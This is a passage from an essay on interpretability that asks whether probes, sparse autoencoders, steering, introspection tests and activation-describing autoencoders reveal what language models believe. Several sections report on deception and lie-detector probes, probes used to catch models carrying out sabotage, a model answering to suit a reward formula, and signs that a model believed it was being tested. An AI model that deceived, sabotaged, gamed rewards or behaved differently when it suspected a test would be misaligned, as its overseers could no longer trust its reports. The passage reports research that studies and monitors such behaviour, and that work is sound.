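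Putnam's mapping can be made only after watching the rock, and it doesn't predict what the rock will do at 12:08. Chalmers objects that a real implementation has to be reliable. Whenever the rock is in state A, however it got there, it must go on to state B, and states that never came up during those seven minutes must also lead where the machine's rules require. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects this appeal to what would have happened. Chalmers himself shows that reliability isn't enough for machines without inputs, since any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would still implement all of them. He therefore requires the system to have separate parts that match the separate parts of the machine's state. Even then, Shagrir points out in *computation implementation cognition*, one system may implement several automata at once.

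Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. The alignment it guarantees holds under interventions as well as for the network's actual behavior, and conditions of this kind were supposed to exclude rocks. The theorem is weaker in one respect, since a rock does not solve any task and so would not satisfy the last assumption.

Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation would not help. In his view, people assign computational states to physical things, whereas photosynthesis happens in a leaf whether or not anyone describes it. He is right that someone has to decide which voltage counts as 1. But after that, they can't choose what the machine will output when they change that voltage. Experiments can therefore show that an interpretation is wrong, even though interpretation involves some free choices.

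### Narrowing the choice

One reply to all these results is to allow only simple mappings. This excludes the translation that computed XOR and removes the perfect scores of untrained language models. It also fits how networks compute. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. But the restriction does not help when the competing explanations are all simple. There were thousands of interpretations of the XOR circuits, and they used nothing more complicated than a cut-off for each neuron.

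Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, U and V, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is switched off, so there are two circuits of the same size. If V is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that leaves out V predicts 0. Setting U to 1 in the same way rules out the explanation that leaves out U. Only the larger circuit, which contains both units, predicts the output correctly in both cases.

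Requiring an explanation to work on new inputs and interventions is therefore a stronger test than requiring it to be simple, and would also have exposed the translation that worked only for familiar names. Geiger and colleagues argue that explanations are mostly useful for predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has observed. If a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces because she has a general idea of sameness, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was too general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation not only to predict outputs correctly but also to have intermediate steps that match the activations at each layer. That excludes an algorithm that gets the right answers through different steps, although researchers still have to decide what counts as a match.

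New tests cannot separate two explanations that agree about every possible intervention, such as a pair that differ only in which value they call 1. Testing is also never complete. Researchers could check how well these standards work on networks for which the right answer is known, as Jonas and Kording recommend. An engineer could build 20 networks, choosing one of two algorithms for each by coin toss, and then shuffle the neurons to disguise them. A team with full access to the networks would have to name the algorithm in each. By guessing, it would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts. If both algorithms passed the team's tests in most of the networks, the tests would be too weak even for cases with a definite answer.

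A third response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that treat different quantities as basic but make identical predictions. The ambiguity remains, but it may be harmless. An engineer who wants to stop a network from making a certain mistake can use any explanation that shows how to do it. This response works only while the explanations' predictions agree. If two of them predict different outputs for an untried input, at least one is wrong, and the engineer should run the network on that input to check them.

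### From algorithms to content

What a network represents can be clear even when its algorithm is ambiguous. Suppose the inputs to the XOR network come from sensors on the front and back doors of a house, with 1 meaning open. Under all 45,543 interpretations, the output is 1 when exactly one door is open. If the output represents anything, it represents whether exactly one door is open, whichever interpretation is correct.

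One algorithm has an intermediate state that indicates that at least one door is open, while the other has an intermediate state that indicates that the front door is open and the back door shut. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that a state represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Whether a state meets the second condition depends on what the rest of the network does with it, and therefore on the algorithm. If it is undetermined which algorithm the network uses, it is also undetermined whether the network ever represents that at least one door is open.

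The third condition raises another problem. Suppose the network compares pictures and treats two different faces as the same. We could say that it computes sameness and has misrepresented this pair. We could also say that it perfectly computes a slightly different function, which has an exception for this pair, and has made no mistake. The second algorithm fits the network better, but only the first allows the network to be wrong, so whether it has got something wrong about the world depends on which algorithm we choose.

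Ruth's belief could be ambiguous in the same way. Her brain might store the bank's closing time and use it to work out when to leave, or it might store only a habit of leaving at half past four. Either would produce the same behaviour in an ordinary week, but she believes that the bank closes at five only if her brain stores the closing time. If the bank moved next door to her office and kept the same hours, someone who knew the closing time could leave just before five, while someone with only the habit would still leave at half past four. Her brain could subtract the length of the walk from five o'clock, or add it to the current time and compare the result with five, and her belief would be the same. An investigator trying to read the belief would therefore have to find out whether her brain stores the closing time, but not which calculation it uses.

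Even if only one algorithm fit the network, it would not show whether the inputs came from doors or from switches on a pump. Tracing the wires to the sensors would answer that, but it would not rule out Quine's reinterpretation of the doors as the regions of space they fill.

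## Finding and changing what a language model represents

The inputs and outputs of a language model are words, so an investigator does not have to guess what they mean. It is less clear what the activations in between represent. Suppose Ruth asks a model when to leave for the bank, and it answers half past four. The model may have represented the bank as closing at five and worked backwards, or it may have produced a time that often appears in answers to such questions.

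### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for the concepts a model is using, from propositional interpretability, the search for its attitudes to whole propositions. Finding *bank* and *five o'clock* active in the model would identify concepts it was using but, as with Ruth's own brain, would not show what it believed about closing times.

Chalmers's central challenge for the field is what he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the computational facts about a system, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list its attitudes over time. In his own example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and adopts the goal of making that move. For the model advising Ruth, a log might look like this:

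| Attitude | Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The bank closes at five | 0.9 |
| Goal | Ruth pays in her cheque today | |
| Judgment | If Ruth leaves at half past four, she will arrive in time | 0.8 |

A complete log is impossible if a model, like Dennett's believers, has endlessly many trivial beliefs. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or letting a user search for the ones that matter. A better logger would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. Inferring a model's attitudes from computational facts is a version of Lewis's problem of inferring Karl's attitudes from physical facts.

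Chalmers accepts that a model's attitudes may depend on its environment, and offers three ways to handle this. The logger could take facts about the environment as additional input, record only narrow content, or replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". These are reasonable answers for someone who wants to check a model's plans, since that person usually knows what environment the model is in.

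Chalmers also has an answer for people who deny that such systems have beliefs. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 without deciding whether it has a mind. He calls states like these generalized propositional attitudes. The idea lets research go ahead, but because even a thermostat could have such an attitude, finding one in a model is little evidence that the model believes things as Ruth does. Where a model's answers change with the wording of a question, he suggests that it may have no stable belief on the matter, much as people sometimes half-believe something.

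### Linear probes

A linear probe is a decoder for artificial networks. To build a probe for truth, researchers run a model on many statements labelled true or false and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight to each activation, as a brain decoder does for each voxel, so that the weighted sum is higher for true statements than for false ones. Finally, they test the probe on new statements. A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

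The score measures whether a weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups. It does not show that the model uses that sum, or that the sum separates the groups by truth. Chalmers describes one case that addresses the first problem. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a white piece instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board.

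Probes for truth and deception have a mixed record in new settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains one way they fail. A model knows a secret bit and must tell the truth to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival:

| Secret bit | Listener | True value | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |

If researchers train the probe only on allies, the last two columns are identical, and nothing in the data determines which one the probe has learned. A probe that learned the required answer will always be right with allies and always wrong with rivals. Across four models, the average AUC of such probes outside their training setting was 0.376, worse than guessing. Probes trained on both kinds of listener reached 1.000 at the final layer, even for a model that lied to the rival every time. The information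 about the truth was therefore present, although the study describes this as a finding about what can be decoded, "not about belief or use".

Other studies also suggest that training data matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false views, and attributed the differences between the probes mainly to their training examples. A probe trained on bare factual statements could struggle in conversation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception. In only eight cases did the probe for a given type rank among the top three at detecting it. If all 16 probes were ranked each time, chance alone would produce about three such cases. Some types, such as forgery, set off many of the probes, so those probes may have detected a general intent to deceive.

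The most favourable results come from a larger and more varied training set. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples of falsehood and applied them to models carrying out sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each model caught more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 or the tested model's own report. Probes also detected politically motivated falsehoods. Probes can therefore work in new settings, and developers have good reason to use them as alarms for falsehood, but such an alarm does not identify which proposition the model takes to be true.

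### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder builds its own list of features. It is a small network that takes in a model's activations, a, and tries to reproduce them at its output, â. Between the two is a much larger layer of units, f, nearly all of which must be zero at any moment. In a common version, training minimises

(a − â)² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

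where the first term is the squared error summed over all the activations, and λ sets the penalty for using many units at once. Each unit in the large layer then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Chalmers describes one in an Anthropic model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively.

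Training succeeds if a few units can rebuild the activations, whether or not those units mean anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that a label may predict when a unit is active but describe only something that tends to accompany its real trigger. Even a good label can mislead about content. Chalmers notes that a unit called "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters someone, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept.

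In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units in each autoencoder, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. If the model had one true list of features, they should all have found it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to break activations down, not an inventory of what the model uses.

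Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make this look less damaging. The features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Many of the unstable features responded to rare details of spelling or wording, and some described the same small region of activation space in different ways. Suppose a model's activity varies in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the point (1, 1) as one step east and one step north, and another as 1.41 steps north-east. The two autoencoders would share no features, even though they describe the same plane. Claiming that the model has the concept *north-east* therefore requires a further reason to prefer the second description.

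### Steering

Probes and autoencoders mostly show what information is present. Steering tests what the model does with it. Researchers typically average the activations for prompts that involve a concept, subtract the average for prompts that do not, and add the resulting vector v to the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering succeeds if the intended behaviour changes, other behaviour stays the same, and a random vector of equal length has less effect.

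Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, steered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet about someone who grabbed a carrot. Without steering, the model rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". They made a vector for the difference between planning to write "rabbit" and planning to write "mouse", and added it to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When the vector was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", but they put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some verses contained garbled phrases such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations instead of adding to them should have been more precise, but it had no effect on this model.

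The vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked the model for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. A vector for the difference between "even is rewarded" and "even is penalised" produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, and every reply was still a number. This is better evidence that the state represented something about the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

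Steering also has unintended effects. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that a strong vector for "vegetables" led a Claude model to write that fruits and vegetables were good for it, when he had asked about something else. Still stronger vectors produced garbled text. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) steered the open model Qwen3-235B towards various concepts and asked whether it had been given the feeling of having hands. At one setting, 29% of its coherent replies were yes.

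Researchers can also edit weights, which is closer to changing a lasting belief. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit did more than make it repeat a sentence. But when other researchers gave it the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A belief has many consequences, and the edit produced only some of them. Dennett's surgeon faced a similar problem with Tom's invented brother.

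### Asking the model

If a model could report its own states accurately, decoding them would be unnecessary. To test this ability, Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, then added a vector for a randomly chosen word, such as "dust", to its activations. He counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

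Later studies used open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of Gemma 3 27B. One was the base model, trained only to continue text. In another, researchers had removed the direction that produces refusals.

| Study and model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Not counted separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
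| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms*, Gemma 3 27B, base | About 40% | Not meaningful | 42.3% |
| *Mechanisms*, Gemma 3 27B, trained as an assistant | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms*, the same without refusals | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The base model reported noticing a thought about as often without an injection as with one, so its reports did not show whether a thought had been injected. The assistant models rarely raised false alarms but usually missed the injection. The false-alarm rate also depends on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that when Llama 3.3 70B was first given a document favourable to machine introspection, it reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

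An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports three false alarms in 972 trials for one model, and no answers wrongly changed to yes on 100 factual questions. Avoiding yes-or-no questions is a better safeguard. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked three smaller models which of ten positions held the injected concept, and all three did better than the 10% expected from guessing. At least some models therefore seem to detect injected concepts.

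When Qwen3-235B noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 3,542 times out of 4,733. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. They think correct answers occur because the injection itself makes the model more likely to say the word for the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports separating detection from naming, since it traced them to largely different parts of the network.

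Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models can even recognize an internal change as internal. They added trials in which they left the model's activations unaltered and instead used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose whether its prompt had been manipulated, its activations had been altered, or neither, it performed near chance. Its reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and be right every time without representing any thought. So far, these reports are little help in learning what a model believes about a bank.

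### Descriptions in ordinary language

Since a model's own testimony is unreliable, researchers have trained other networks to describe its activations. In the approach described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert activations from one model into the input of a second model, the oracle, along with a question. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they know. The oracle may still guess a plausible answer from the question, and its failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activations don't represent it. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle that has had further training can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations.

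The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no questions. It works in four steps:

1. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single set of activations and writes a short description.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and corrects the reconstructor's errors.
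4. The researchers read the descriptions.

The team first trained both copies on summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions in readable English. They scored reconstruction the same way as R² for the worm, where 1 is perfect, and three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two networks had not developed a private code. The descriptions also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and the team later found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

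Many individual claims in the descriptions were false. For example, a description for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were right more often than those that did not. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes, which is sensible but doesn't help to establish a specific detail, such as whether a bank closes at five or six.

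Some descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested when its output did not say so. The team could not check this directly, so they changed things that should affect such a belief. These descriptions became less common, or no more common, when the tests looked more realistic. They also became more or less common as the team steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts would respond in the same way. They are right that these checks do not distinguish a belief from such a state, but the checks do show that the descriptions track something relevant.

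Their more general objection is that a description can be good enough to rebuild the activations without being true. Denamganaï (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "five" and "six" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activations. The reconstruction score would not change, but anyone reading the descriptions would get the bank's hours wrong. The two codes fit the evidence equally well, as Quine's rival translations do.

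Denamganaï then tested how much the descriptions help a reader, using two open models and about 95 conversations for each. The reader had to pick out a true account of a conversation from false ones. The score was

gain = (result − result with mismatched evidence) / (perfect result − result with mismatched evidence)

When the false accounts differed from the true one in only a claim or two, a language model that read the descriptions gained 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. When it read the conversation itself, it gained 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation the activations came from.

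A description of a model's activations is most valuable when it reveals something the conversation does not. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text could match or beat earlier methods of describing activations on common tests. But in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate about an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or a book's period when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The model evidently had information that it did not use when asked directly.

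Bazzani and Mossing had less success finding out why a model gave a wrong answer. They hinted at an incorrect option by marking it, then used the descriptions to judge whether the hint had caused the model's mistake. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder helped, and they suspect that the activations may contain little information about the cause. Denamganaï's results make this less likely, at least for the two models in that study, because a linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer even though the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by rewarding true ones late in training, but applying that reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

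### Content or useful correlation

The case for attributing content to a network's states is strongest when reading them and intervening on them support the same interpretation. The Othello network's states carry information about the board, the network uses them to choose moves, and they can be wrong, as they were after researchers altered them. According to Chalmers, Harding set out these three conditions for representation in 2024. Šekrst and Geld themselves describe a similar success with a language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and answered Austin. When researchers substituted a feature for California, it answered Sacramento. That result is hard to explain without saying that the feature stood for a state, because replacing it changed the answer to the matching capital.

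Someone who thinks these tools find only useful correlations can reply that most of the evidence is not like this. Truth probes can give reversed results when the listener changes, autoencoders differ in most of the features they find, and fluent descriptions contain false claims. Interventions rule out mere correlation, but a state that affects the answer might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain words. More than one circuit can also explain the same behaviour. On this view, a developer can use these tools to catch dangerous behaviour without crediting the model with any beliefs.

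There is good evidence that language models represent concepts and simple facts about a small domain, such as a board game, so the sceptic goes too far in doubting this. The sceptic has the stronger case about attitudes such as belief and desire, because few of these experiments try to tell one attitude from another.

An experiment could test whether a method can distinguish what a model believes from what it wants. One team would train 30 copies of a model on documents about an invented bank. A coin toss would decide whether each copy learned that the bank closed at five and acquired the goal of getting it to close at six, or the reverse. A second team, after practising on other copies trained on other facts, would try to name the time each test copy believed and the time it wanted. They could examine the copy's weights, and its activations as it handled questions about the bank's location,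 but could not see anything it wrote about opening hours. The bank and both times would be present in every copy, so a team whose method detected only concepts would have to guess, and would get 24 or more of the 30 copies right about once in 1,400 attempts.

The second team would then change only the state they had identified as the belief, to make the copy believe that the bank already closed at the time the copy wanted. If they had found the belief, the copy should recommend a different time to set off and give a different answer about whether Ruth could pay in a cheque at half past five, in both French and English. It should also stop asking the bank to change its hours, because it would believe its goal had been met. If it gave the new closing time when asked but kept asking the bank to adopt it, the team would have found a cause of that answer but not the belief.
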